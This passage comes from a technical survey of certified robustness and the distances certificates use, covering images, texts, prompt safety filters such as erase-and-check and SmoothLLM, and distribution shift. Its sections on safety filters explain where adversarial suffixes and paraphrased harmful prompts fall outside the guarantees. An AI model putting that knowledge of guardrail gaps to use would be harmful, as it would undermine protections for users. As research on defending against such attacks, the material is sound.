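For a two-way choice between variations x₀ and x₁, the same reasoning as for Lipschitz margins gives a certified radius for the reference image:

|d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

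If the distances from the reference to the two variations are 0.45 and 0.30, and the variations' embeddings are 0.6 apart, no change to the reference with an ℓ2 norm below 0.25 can reverse which variation is judged closer.

DreamSim's networks have no such Lipschitz constant, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a new network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then fitted it to NIGHTS. They tried margins of 0.2 to 0.5, much larger than DreamSim's 0.05, because a larger margin gives a larger certified radius. The table shows the percentage of choices that match people's, first on unchanged images and then with a certificate at three ℓ2 radii.

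| Margin in training | No change | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.4 | 83.3 | 65.4 | 43.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

One baseline for these scores is a rule that always picks the first variation. It ignores the reference image, so no change to the reference can affect its answer. If the two answers are equally common, this rule has a certified score of 50% at every radius. LipSim beats it at 36/255 but not at 72/255 or 108/255.

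The proofs probably understate LipSim's robustness by a wide margin. The version that scores 85.6% on unaltered images scored 82.9% under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but its certified score is only 11.2% even at a smaller radius of 0.42 (108/255). Scores under attack can overstate robustness, though, because attacks can miss errors. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, Ghazanfari and colleagues measured 61.8% under attack, while Croce and colleagues later measured 46.6% or 53.1%, depending on the version.

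ℓ2 has an easier job here than in an ordinary certificate. It doesn't have to match human perception, because it only limits how far the learned distance can be pushed off. The limit is useful only for small changes, however. LipSim's distance never exceeds 2, so the bound is empty once the ℓ2 change reaches 2. Brightening every value of a 224×224 colour image by 0.05 is an ℓ2 change of about 19. People hardly mind such a change, and a perceptual distance should treat it as small, but LipSim's certificate can't guarantee that it does.

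### Center smoothing

Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021, also combines a perceptual distance with ℓ2. It adapts randomized smoothing to networks that output something like an image rather than a class. It finds a small ball, in the chosen output distance, that contains at least half of the network's outputs on the noisy copies, and returns the centre of that ball instead of counting votes.

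If an attacker changes the input slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new inputs still overlap heavily. A slightly larger ball around the old centre therefore contains more than half of the new outputs. Two balls that each contain more than half of the same outputs must have an output in common, so the triangle inequality limits the distance between their centres. The certificate guarantees that an input change of at most ε in ℓ2 moves the output by at most a computed perceptual distance.

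The perceptual distance applies only to the output, so the inputs covered still form an ℓ2 ball. Ghazanfari and colleagues, whose method competes with this one, add that perceptual distances generally violate the triangle inequality. The proof must then use an approximate version, which they say makes the bound excessively loose. They also object to the amount of computation needed to run the network on so many noisy copies.

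### Robust distances without certificates

Croce and colleagues obtained much stronger results by giving up proofs. They took CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, trained it further against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and used the angle between two images' embeddings as the distance between them. The table shows agreement with people on NIGHTS. The last two columns show agreement when the reference image is attacked.

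| Distance | No attack | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

Training for robustness usually lowers accuracy, but here it raised agreement with human judgments from 87.2% to 92.3%, before any fitting to human choices. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. If so, training within an ℓ∞ ball can help build a perceptual distance, even though ℓ∞ is itself a poor one.

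The gains are smaller on BAPPS, a dataset of small photograph patches with various distortions. There the fitted network agrees with people on 74.7% of choices, but on only 29.2% under the ℓ∞ attack and 20.0% under the ℓ2 attack. In the test with unsafe images, a version trained to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings still recognized 75.0% of them after the attack, compared with 4.2% for ordinary CLIP.

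Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use robust features to explain a classifier's decisions by searching for a small, meaningful change to an image that would alter the prediction. Searching with pixel distances or an ordinary network's features tends to produce adversarial examples instead. They therefore measure the length of a path of gradually changing images by how much the features change in several layers of a robust network. They use Euclidean distance within each layer because they consider it a more reliable guide to perception there than in pixel space.

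### Projected displacement

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, avoid networks altogether. They call a direction unsafe at an image x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Their distance, projected displacement, measures how far a change δ goes in the unsafe directions:

d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u).

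Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along u, and g(x, u) is how far one can move along u before the true label changes. The true label provably never changes within a radius of 1, as a certificate requires.

Computing this exact version requires knowing the true label everywhere, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from training data. For ImageNet, they choose 50 representative images from each class and treat the direction from x to each chosen image x̃ of another class as unsafe. They set g to half the ℓ2 distance between x and x̃, because the label must change somewhere before x̃.

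The displacement of a step depends on its direction and on the position of x. Let x be at the origin of a plane, with one image of another class at (4, 0). A step of (1, 0) has a displacement of 0.5, while steps of (−1, 0) and (0, ±1) have a displacement of 0. If x is at (2, 0) instead, the step of (1, 0) has a displacement of 1. Every ℓp norm gives all these steps the same size.

To compare distances, Muthukumar and colleagues applied corruptions such as blur, noise, fog and compression to 5,000 ImageNet images, in 150 combinations of type and severity. They treated these changes as safe, and replacing an image with one from another class as unsafe. Under ℓ∞, many of the safe changes were as large as the unsafe ones, so no radius separated the two groups. Under both projected displacement and DreamSim, a radius could exclude the unsafe changes and include most of the corruptions. Mostly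 the same corruptions were severe under these two distances, although projected displacement gave lower values for some kinds of blur and noise. The comparison uses plots of averages and has no single score to show which distance is better.

Projected displacement needs no human judgements and no trained network, so nobody can fool it with an adversarial example in the usual sense. But it still depends heavily on ℓ2. With g set to half the distance, d(x, δ) ≤ 1 means that

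⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩ ≤ ½‖x̃ − x‖₂² for every chosen image x̃ of another class.

Expanding ‖x + δ − x̃‖₂² shows that this condition is equivalent to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖x + δ − x̃‖₂. The ball of radius 1 therefore contains exactly the images that are at least as close to x in ℓ2 distance as to any of the chosen images. The ball is only as reliable as a nearest-neighbor classifier that compares images pixel by pixel.

This explains why the method handles noise well. In a space with many dimensions, random noise moves x very little in any fixed direction, so it brings x no closer to the chosen images. The same explanation suggests that the method will miss unsafe changes to only part of a picture. Replacing the goldfinch in the last section's photograph with a pineapple is an ℓ2 change of 19. Unless a chosen image of another class lies within 38 of the original, the displacement is at most 1 and the change counts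 as safe. On a 224×224 colour image, a distance of 38 means a typical difference of only 0.1 per value, and unrelated photographs usually differ by more. The experiments wouldn't reveal this problem, because their unsafe changes replace the whole picture.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a partial remedy that counts only the pixels of the main object. In one of their examples, corrupting only the object produces a displacement of 0.68 in the standard version and 1.78 in this one. This requires another network to find the object, so there is again a network that an attacker could try to fool.

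The paper doesn't certify any classifier under projected displacement. It tests existing classifiers only on changes that also lie within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 16/255. The best one classified 25% of images correctly when attacks could use the full ball, and 32% when their projected displacement was also limited. The paper finds these limited changes by attacking under ℓ∞ and then projecting the result onto the smaller set, so an attack designed for that set might find more errors.

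### What an embedding certificate covers

A certificate can also be stated in an embedding space. Suppose a network f computes the embedding and a simple classifier makes the decision from it. The certificate then guarantees that the decision stays the same for every embedding within r of f(x), so a raw input x′ gets the same decision as x if ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ r. A user can check this for any x′ by computing its embedding, but doesn't know in advance which raw inputs will pass.

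If the embedding network f has a known Lipschitz constant L, a certificate of radius r in embedding distance covers every raw input within r/L of x. LipSim's network has L = 1, but its distance is 1 minus the cosine, which is half the squared distance between embeddings of length 1. A certificate of radius r in LipSim's distance would therefore cover every raw change with an ℓ2 size up to √(2r), or about 0.45 for r = 0.1. It would also cover any larger change that barely moves the embedding, but identifying those changes requires running the network. Without a bound on f, the certificate guarantees no particular radius for raw inputs, because a tiny change to x might move its embedding further than r.

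*Kernel of Partition Paths* (Mahler, 2026) states such a certificate for tables of data, using random forests, which are collections of decision trees that sort inputs by questions such as whether an income is below a threshold. The distance between two inputs depends on how much their paths through the trees differ. Two customers whose incomes differ by one dollar can be far apart if a threshold falls between those incomes, while customers with very different incomes are at distance zero if they follow the same path in every tree.

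A linear model then makes the prediction from an embedding in which squared Euclidean distance equals this path distance. If the model's weights have length ‖w‖₂, a path distance of D can change its score by at most ‖w‖₂√D, so the prediction is safe while this bound is smaller than the score's absolute value. Mahler states that the guarantee holds in the forest's distance, not in any norm on the raw data, and that it covers the linear model, not the original forest. Someone who needs to know how much an income can change in dollars has to analyse the thresholds separately.

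Systems that work on raw images and must resist attackers still tend to use ℓ2. Perceptual hashes, for example, are short codes that let a platform recognize altered copies of known images. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) certifies that a copy will still match after any change with an ℓ2 size of up to σΦ⁻¹(pA). This radius is a form of the randomized smoothing formula, where pA is a lower bound on the probability of a match under noise. For one hash, the defence raised the average certified radius from 0.13 to 0.30. The certificate covers only images whose pixels are close in ℓ2, although the hash is meant to recognize images that look alike.

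## Distances between texts

A pixel value can change by 1/255 without visibly changing the image, but a text is a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, so the smallest possible change adds, removes or replaces a whole symbol, which can reverse the meaning. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One standard way to turn a token into numbers is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. The vectors for any two different tokens are √2 apart under ℓ2, so "safe" is as far from "harmless" as it is from "banana". Texts also differ in length, and an ℓp norm can't compare lists of different lengths. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) call it an open problem to find a neighbourhood of texts that is both meaningful and practical to compute with.

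### Four distances and two pairs of sentences

Researchers mostly use four substitutes:

- Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different tokens.
- Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Some researchers count edits to characters, others edits to tokens.
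- A synonym-substitution set contains every text that can be made by swapping words for entries in a list of approved synonyms.
- Embedding distance compares the two texts' embeddings, often as 1 minus the cosine, as DreamSim does for images.

The table compares two sentences with "The drug is safe for young children", counting each word as one token.

| Second sentence | Hamming | Edit |
|---|---|---|
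| The drug is not safe for young children | 5 | 1 |
| Toddlers can take the medicine without harm | 7 | 7 |

The Hamming distance is 5 after adding a blank to the end of the shorter sentence so that the lengths match. Inserting "not" shifts every later word by one place, so all of them count as changed.

Both distances put the contradiction closer than the paraphrase, so any ball that includes the paraphrase also includes the contradiction. Tramèr and colleagues described this misalignment for images. An edit radius of 7 would cover every text of seven words or fewer, so a classifier certified at that radius would have to give them all the same label. Counting character edits instead of word edits doesn't help, because "not safe" and "now safe" differ by one letter.

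How much this matters depends on the label. All three sentences are about medicine, so a topic classifier should treat them alike, but a filter that checks medical advice should treat them differently.

A synonym list can allow "medicine" for "drug" without allowing "not", but it excludes the table's paraphrase, which rearranges the whole sentence. Researchers also used such lists for a computational reason. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains that interval bound propagation needs a box around the embeddings of all allowed words. If any word can replace any other, the box contains every sentence of that length, and verification becomes impossible. *CluCERT* (2025) instead randomly replaces some words with near-synonyms and takes a vote. Its certificates cover changes to a few words, not a new sentence structure.

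### Masking and deleting words

Randomized smoothing for images adds Gaussian noise, which doesn't work for tokens because they are discrete. One alternative, RanMASK, hides a fixed share of the tokens at random. If the mask hides every position where two texts differ, the masked copies are identical and get the same vote, which limits how much the vote totals for the two texts can differ. The resulting certificate is in Hamming distance, so it doesn't cover inserted or deleted words.

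*RS-Del* (2023) deletes tokens instead, but its certificate also covers insertions and replacements, because deleting the tokens that differ makes the original and edited texts identical. Suppose the method deletes each token with probability 0.9 and an attacker replaces r tokens. All the replaced tokens disappear with probability 0.9^r, so the winning class can lose at most 1 − 0.9^r of the vote. If it starts with 95%, it keeps at least 54% after five replacements but may keep only 48% after six. With two classes, the certificate therefore covers five edits.

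The classifier receives only a tenth of the text, which may be enough for a long review. For the seven-word sentence about the drug, 48% of the copies would contain no words.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) therefore delete a larger share of long texts than of short ones. On four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, this raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most about two points. They also report that the median number of texts in a certified ball grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about six extra edits are enough to produce that growth, because each usually multiplies the number of texts by at least 50,000. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

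### Lipschitz bounds in edit distance

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the Lipschitz margin argument, which needs no sampling, and count distance in character edits. They round the certified radius down to a whole number, so a radius of 2.3 covers any two edits.

As with images, the method multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants. But edit distance works only for the input, because later layers produce sequences of vectors instead of characters. For those layers, the method uses ERP distance, a relative of edit distance that measures each insertion, deletion or replacement with an ℓp norm, so p must still be chosen inside the network. On AG-News, a dataset of news topics, ordinary accuracy was 65.2% with p = ∞ and 74.8% with p = 2.

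The table gives percentages of test texts, for the value of p with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The "exact" column comes from checking every text one edit away, which is possible because there are finitely many of them.

| Dataset | No edits | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
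| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

The proofs miss much of the real robustness on every dataset except Fake-News, where only 50 texts were tested. The certified scores on SST-2 are also far below those of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which would be correct and certified on about 56% of texts at any radius. The method's advantage is that it is much faster than trying every edit, taking about a hundredth of a second per text on AG-News instead of 29 seconds.

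The method covers small convolutional networks but not transformers, which today's language models use. Transformers lack a global Lipschitz constant, and they usually take as input tokens that combine several characters. Changing one character can change how the tokenizer splits a word, so one character edit may result in several token edits.

### Certificates for safety filters

For a filter that screens prompts, the main error to rule out is labelling a harmful prompt safe. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, do this with a procedure called erase-and-check:

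1. Make shortened copies of the prompt by erasing its last token, its last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens.
2. Run the filter on the prompt and on every copy.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them.

If the filter flags a prompt, the procedure will also flag that prompt with up to d tokens added at the end, because one of the copies it checks is the original prompt. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, whatever the value of d. It was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a smaller trained classifier. Raising d increases computing time and can cause more false alarms. With d = 20, the procedure labelled 97% and 98% of safe prompts correctly with these two filters. Another version of the procedure covers tokens added anywhere in the prompt, but the number of copies it must check grows exponentially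 with d.

The distance here is the number of tokens added to a harmful prompt. It isn't symmetric, because the guarantee covers additions but not deletions. Paraphrases are also outside the guarantee, since erasing words from a paraphrase doesn't recover the original. Additions can also change whether a prompt is harmful. "How do I kill" may look harmful, but "How do I kill a frozen program" is safe. If the filter flags the first, the procedure must also flag the second. To reduce such errors, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues train the smaller classifier to treat shortened safe prompts as safe.

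More recent certificates use similar distances. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers up to d tokens added to a text together with a small change to an accompanying image. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certification to whole conversations. In synthetic dialogues it allows five edits by default, which excludes most paraphrases. For production models it measures distance with a sentence-embedding network, so it covers a paraphrase only if its embedding is close enough to the original's.

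SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and takes a vote. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its certificate, which assumes that an adversarial ending stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. If the changes to each copy disable the ending with probability 0.8, the probability that they disable it in at least half of five copies is 0.94. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the strict assumption with a probabilistic one. Neither version covers a harmful request paraphrased in ordinary language, which a few character changes would not disable.

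Kezins and colleagues certify regions of activations instead of regions of text. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of three filters, drew boxes around the resulting activations, and calculated the lowest score the filter could give anywhere in each box. Each filter would pass some points in its boxes as harmless. The calculation combines the worst value of every coordinate, so these points may not correspond to any text, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert them back into prompts. They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and estimated that the filters would catch 90%, 80% and 55% of the fitted distributions at the usual threshold. A paraphrase is covered only if its activation lands in the region. For the largest filter, the activations of only 23% of new toxic texts landed in the single box.

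### Guarantees over a distribution of prompts

Some guarantees use no distance between prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's randomly sampled answer to one particular prompt is harmful. A paraphrase is a different prompt, so it needs its own bound.

*BEAVER* (2025) uses 300 sampled prompts per task to bound how often a model is risky on prompts from a chosen distribution. If the model were risky on none of the 300, one could conclude with 95% confidence that it is risky on fewer than 1% of prompts in the distribution. The bound covers paraphrases to the extent that the distribution contains them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also specifies a distribution over prompts, then searches it for prompts that produce rare, severe behaviour. It found such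 behaviour in all 12 models it tested.

But attackers choose their prompts deliberately. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that a low average error rate doesn't limit the harm when an adversary picks the cases.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests paraphrases directly by generating rewordings of a model's answer, discarding those that change the meaning, and checking whether a safety filter gives the rest the same label. This is closest to what users want to know, but it only measures the filter on the generated rewordings and proves nothing about others.

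### What determines an embedding distance

An embedding distance could in principle put paraphrases close together and contradictions far apart. However, two models that make the same predictions can have different distances between their embeddings of the same texts.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show this for linear models that recommend items to users. The model predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the user's and item's embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. If we multiply one coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the same coordinate of every user by 3, the predictions stay the same but the angles between item embeddings change.

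| Version | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predictions | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First coordinate rescaled | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second coordinate rescaled | (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The items are unrelated in the first version, similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third, although all three versions contain the same recommendations.

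Whether training produces a single set of cosines depends on its objective. Steck and colleagues consider one objective that penalizes only the combined effect of the user and item embeddings. That effect is the same in every version of the embeddings, so the objective doesn't favor any of them. Another objective penalizes the two sets of embeddings separately and has a unique solution apart from rotations, which leave cosines unchanged, but they say it is an open question whether those cosines best reflect meaning. Their proofs are for linear models, though they expect similar problems in deep networks.

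Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) make a related argument about language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model represents the text so far as a vector λ and each possible next word as a vector γ. It scores each word by the product λ·γ, then converts the scores into probabilities. If we treat the user in the table as the text so far and the items as the only two possible next words, the items have probabilities of 88% and 12% in every row.

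Park and colleagues allow any invertible matrix A, not just one that rescales coordinates. Replacing γ with Aγ and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves every score unchanged. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't single out one inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Adding the same vector to every word also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the cosine between words. For example, adding (5, 0) to both words in the first row raises their cosine from 0 to 0.95.

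One proposal is to choose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are at right angles. This rules out most inner products, but it leaves as many free parameters as the vectors have coordinates, with no principle for setting them. The training process may narrow the choice further. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, can favour solutions in which ordinary Euclidean angles reflect meaning, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

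A certificate in embedding distance is well defined if it names one fixed network. But with a radius of 0.5 in cosine distance, the ball around item 1 contains item 2 only in the second row of the table. The regions that Kezins and colleagues certify have the same problem, because rescaling the activations can change which points their boxes contain. Rescaling wouldn't affect the coverage of a single bell-shaped distribution that can stretch in any direction.

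Evidence that an embedding distance tracks meaning must therefore come from outside the model's predictions, for example from human judgements. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosine similarity in the language model BERT with human judgements and found that it underestimates how similar frequent words are. Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine similarity directly. This removes the arbitrary rescaling, but the distance then depends on which texts the training treats as similar.

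### NIST's result on finite sets of guardrails

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Vassilev had published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. The theorem in the underlying paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), is narrower than the announced claim.

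The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks. There are finitely many algorithms of length n or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. If a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some x, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a proof that the checker accepts, then output the prompt that the proof is about. This program needs only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, which is less than n when n is large, so the statement would be false for that prompt.

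The unprovable fact is about how short a program can produce the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail stops it. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow. For example, a single rule that rejects every prompt would be useless, but it is a finite guardrail that no prompt can evade.

Amer and colleagues prove a more precise limit for filters on a model's output. If the model can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always tell whether an output violates it. If the policy is undecidable, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists, although there may be no practical way to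 find it.

Vassilev's theorem doesn't use a distance or radius, and it doesn't conflict with certificates that do. With Llama 2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, erase-and-check with d = 20 covers about 10⁹⁰ prompts around each prompt that the filter flags, and the proof takes a few lines.

However, combining certificates like this can't guarantee safety against all harmful prompts. Each edit-distance ball contains finitely many texts, so a finite number of balls covers only finitely many prompts. Vassilev shows that the set of blocked prompts is infinite if prompts can have any length, because a blocked prompt can always be made longer. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that no finite blacklist can stop every program in an infinite dangerous set. This limit applies to finite lists of programs or balls, but not to every finite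 set of rules, because a ban on one phrase blocks infinitely many texts.

Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that get past their guardrails, update the guardrails and limit the damage when a guardrail fails. This advice is sensible for prompts outside every certified ball, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

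## Bounds on performance when the data distribution shifts

A hospital that will have older patients and a new scanner next year may need to know how often its diagnostic model will be wrong. A certificate for a single input doesn't provide this, so the hospital needs a bound on the model's average loss over all the cases it will meet, where the loss is a number that measures how bad each answer is. The distance in such a bound is between P, the probability distribution that produced the training and test data, and Q, the distribution that produces the cases in use.

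### Ratios and moves

Suppose that 90% of the images in a driving dataset show daytime and 10% show night, but a car in use meets 80% and 20%. An f-divergence measures this shift through the ratio s = Q(z)/P(z) for each case z. It averages f(s) over P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Three choices of f are common:

- total variation, f(s) = ½|s − 1|, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event
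- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, f(s) = s log s
- chi-squared divergence, f(s) = (s − 1)²

For the driving data, total variation is 0.1, KL is 0.044 and chi-squared is 0.111. Swapping P and Q changes KL to 0.037. Of the three, only total variation is a metric.

None of these numbers depends on how different night images are from daytime ones. They would be the same if the second group were photographs taken at dusk. The Wasserstein distance does depend on this difference. It is based on the plan for moving probability that turns P into Q at the lowest total cost, where the ground cost is the cost of moving one unit of probability from one case to another.

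If the ground cost is a metric d, the lowest average cost of any plan is the 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁. Wₚ uses dᵖ as the ground cost and takes the p-th root of the lowest average cost, so long moves count for more as p grows. In the limit, W∞ is the length of the longest move, however little probability moves that far. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) prove in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that Wₚ never decreases as p increases.

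### Two bounds on the change in loss

Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant L under d. Take any plan that turns P into Q. A move from z to z′ changes the loss by at most L · d(z, z′), so the expected loss changes by at most L times the average length of the moves. Using the cheapest plan gives

|expected loss under Q − expected loss under P| ≤ L · W₁(P, Q).

For a loss between 0 and 1, there is a second bound:

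|expected loss under Q − expected loss under P| ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV is total variation. The argument is the same with a different ground cost. Kuhn and colleagues show that total variation is also a transport cost, with a price of 1 for any move and 0 for staying put. The cheapest plan moves a share TV of the probability, and no move can change the loss by more than 1.

The table applies both bounds to two shifts, for a loss between 0 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant of 2.

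| Shift | W₁ | Wasserstein bound | Total variation | Total variation bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | up to 1 | 1 |
| 5% of the probability moves by 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Total variation can reach 1 in the first row because the moved inputs may never coincide with any of the old ones. A bound of 1 is uninformative because a loss between 0 and 1 can't change by more than that anyway. So only the Wasserstein bound is informative for the first shift, which resembles a slightly miscalibrated sensor. The second shift resembles the arrival of a small group of unusual users, and for it only the total variation bound is informative. Neither bound is informative if both shifts happen together.

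The ground distance also affects the Wasserstein bound. Suppose the "loss" is the average brightness of a 3,072-value image. This loss has a Lipschitz constant 3,072 times as large under ℓ∞ as under ℓ1. The next table gives the bound for two shifts under each norm.

| Shift | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One value per image rises by 1 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 1 |

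The true changes are 0.1 and 0.0003, so the ℓ1 bound is exact for both shifts, while the ℓ∞ bound overestimates the second change by a factor of 3,072. But if the loss is the brightness of a single pixel value, its Lipschitz constant is 1 under all three norms, and the bounds for the first shift are 307 under ℓ1, 5.5 under ℓ2 and 0.1 under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ bound is then exact and the other two are useless, so the best ground norm depends on the loss as well as the shift.

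### Distributionally robust optimization

These bounds apply to a model that already exists. Distributionally robust optimization uses the worst case to choose the model. It picks an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions that might turn out to be the true one, and finds the model whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest:

min over models θ of max over Q in the set of E_Q[loss of θ].

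Here E_Q means the average under Q. If the true distribution is in the set, the model's expected loss can't exceed this worst case.

Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 calculated how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined this way always includes some implausible ones. Later researchers used balls around a reference distribution, usually that of the observed data. These balls can shrink as more data accumulate.

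A ball contains infinitely many distributions, but a dual formula reduces the search to one or two extra numbers. For a transport ball of radius r with ground cost c, the worst expected loss equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of λr + E_P[max over z′ of (loss(z′) − λ · c(z, z′))].

For each case z from P, the inner maximum is the largest value, over all replacements z′, of the loss at z′ minus λ times the ground cost of moving from z to z′. If c is the metric d and λ equals the Lipschitz constant L, no replacement gives a larger value than z itself. The formula then gives Lr plus the expected loss under P, which is the Lipschitz bound again. Other values of λ may give a smaller bound.

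For a KL ball of radius r, the dual is

min over λ > 0 of λr + λ log E_P[exp(loss(z)/λ)].

This formula contains no z′, so it depends only on the losses of cases that P can already produce. The worst distribution weights those cases in proportion to exp(loss/λ), which makes high-loss cases more common. For a chi-squared ball, the worst expected loss is at most the expected loss under P plus √(r · V), where V is the variance of the loss under P.

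### Moved points and reweighted points

A Wasserstein ball therefore lets an adversary replace existing cases with new ones nearby, whereas a KL or chi-squared ball lets the adversary change how often existing cases occur but not add any that have zero probability under P.

The next table gives the worst error rate within three balls, each just large enough to contain the day-and-night shift.

| Error rate under P | Chi-squared, 0.111 | KL, 0.044 | Total variation, 0.1 |
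|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 5.2% | 11% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | up to 10% |

The chi-squared and total variation balls give the same bound for a model that fails on all night images and no others. The bounds differ for a model with rare errors, because making a rare case ten times as common produces a large chi-squared divergence but only a small total variation distance.

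The last row is the most worrying because a model with no errors under P keeps a perfect guarantee in a KL ball of any radius. The ball only reweights cases that occur under P, and the model gets all of those right. If P is a sample of 1,000 test images, a model that classifies all of them correctly would have a worst-case error of zero, whatever it does on other images. Total variation gives a worst-case error of up to 10% because it lets probability move to cases that have zero probability under P. But Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on total variation balls excludes such cases, which would reduce the 10% to 0%.

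Wasserstein balls avoid this problem but are harder to compute with. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (Hsieh and Gan, 2026) chooses investments to do well under the worst distribution of returns in a W₁ ball. An adversary can move each past observation to any point in a box of possible returns. With an ℓ1 ground norm and no short selling, the method only needs to check the points where each asset has either its observed return or its minimum. For n assets and N observations, there may still be N · 2ⁿ such points.

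Hsieh and Gan replace the investor's utility function with a set of straight lines that lie on or above it, and prove a bound on the resulting error. Under ℓ1 or ℓ∞, the approximate problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. They use the ℓ1 version to rebalance 476 assets monthly. Under other ℓp norms, the problem is still convex but not linear. Once the radius exceeds the largest distance between two points in the box, the ball contains every distribution on the box, and past returns do not affect the choice.

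### Which distances bound which

A guarantee stated in one of these distances can sometimes be converted to another, as with the ℓp norms, but many conversions work in only one direction. In the table, D is the largest distance between any two cases.

| From a bound on | follows | In reverse |
|---|---|---|
| chi-squared | KL ≤ log(1 + chi-squared) | nothing |
| KL | TV ≤ √(KL/2) | nothing |
| total variation | W₁ ≤ D · TV | TV ≤ W₁/s, if distinct cases are at least s apart |
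| W₂ | W₁ ≤ W₂ | W₂ ≤ √(D · W₁) |

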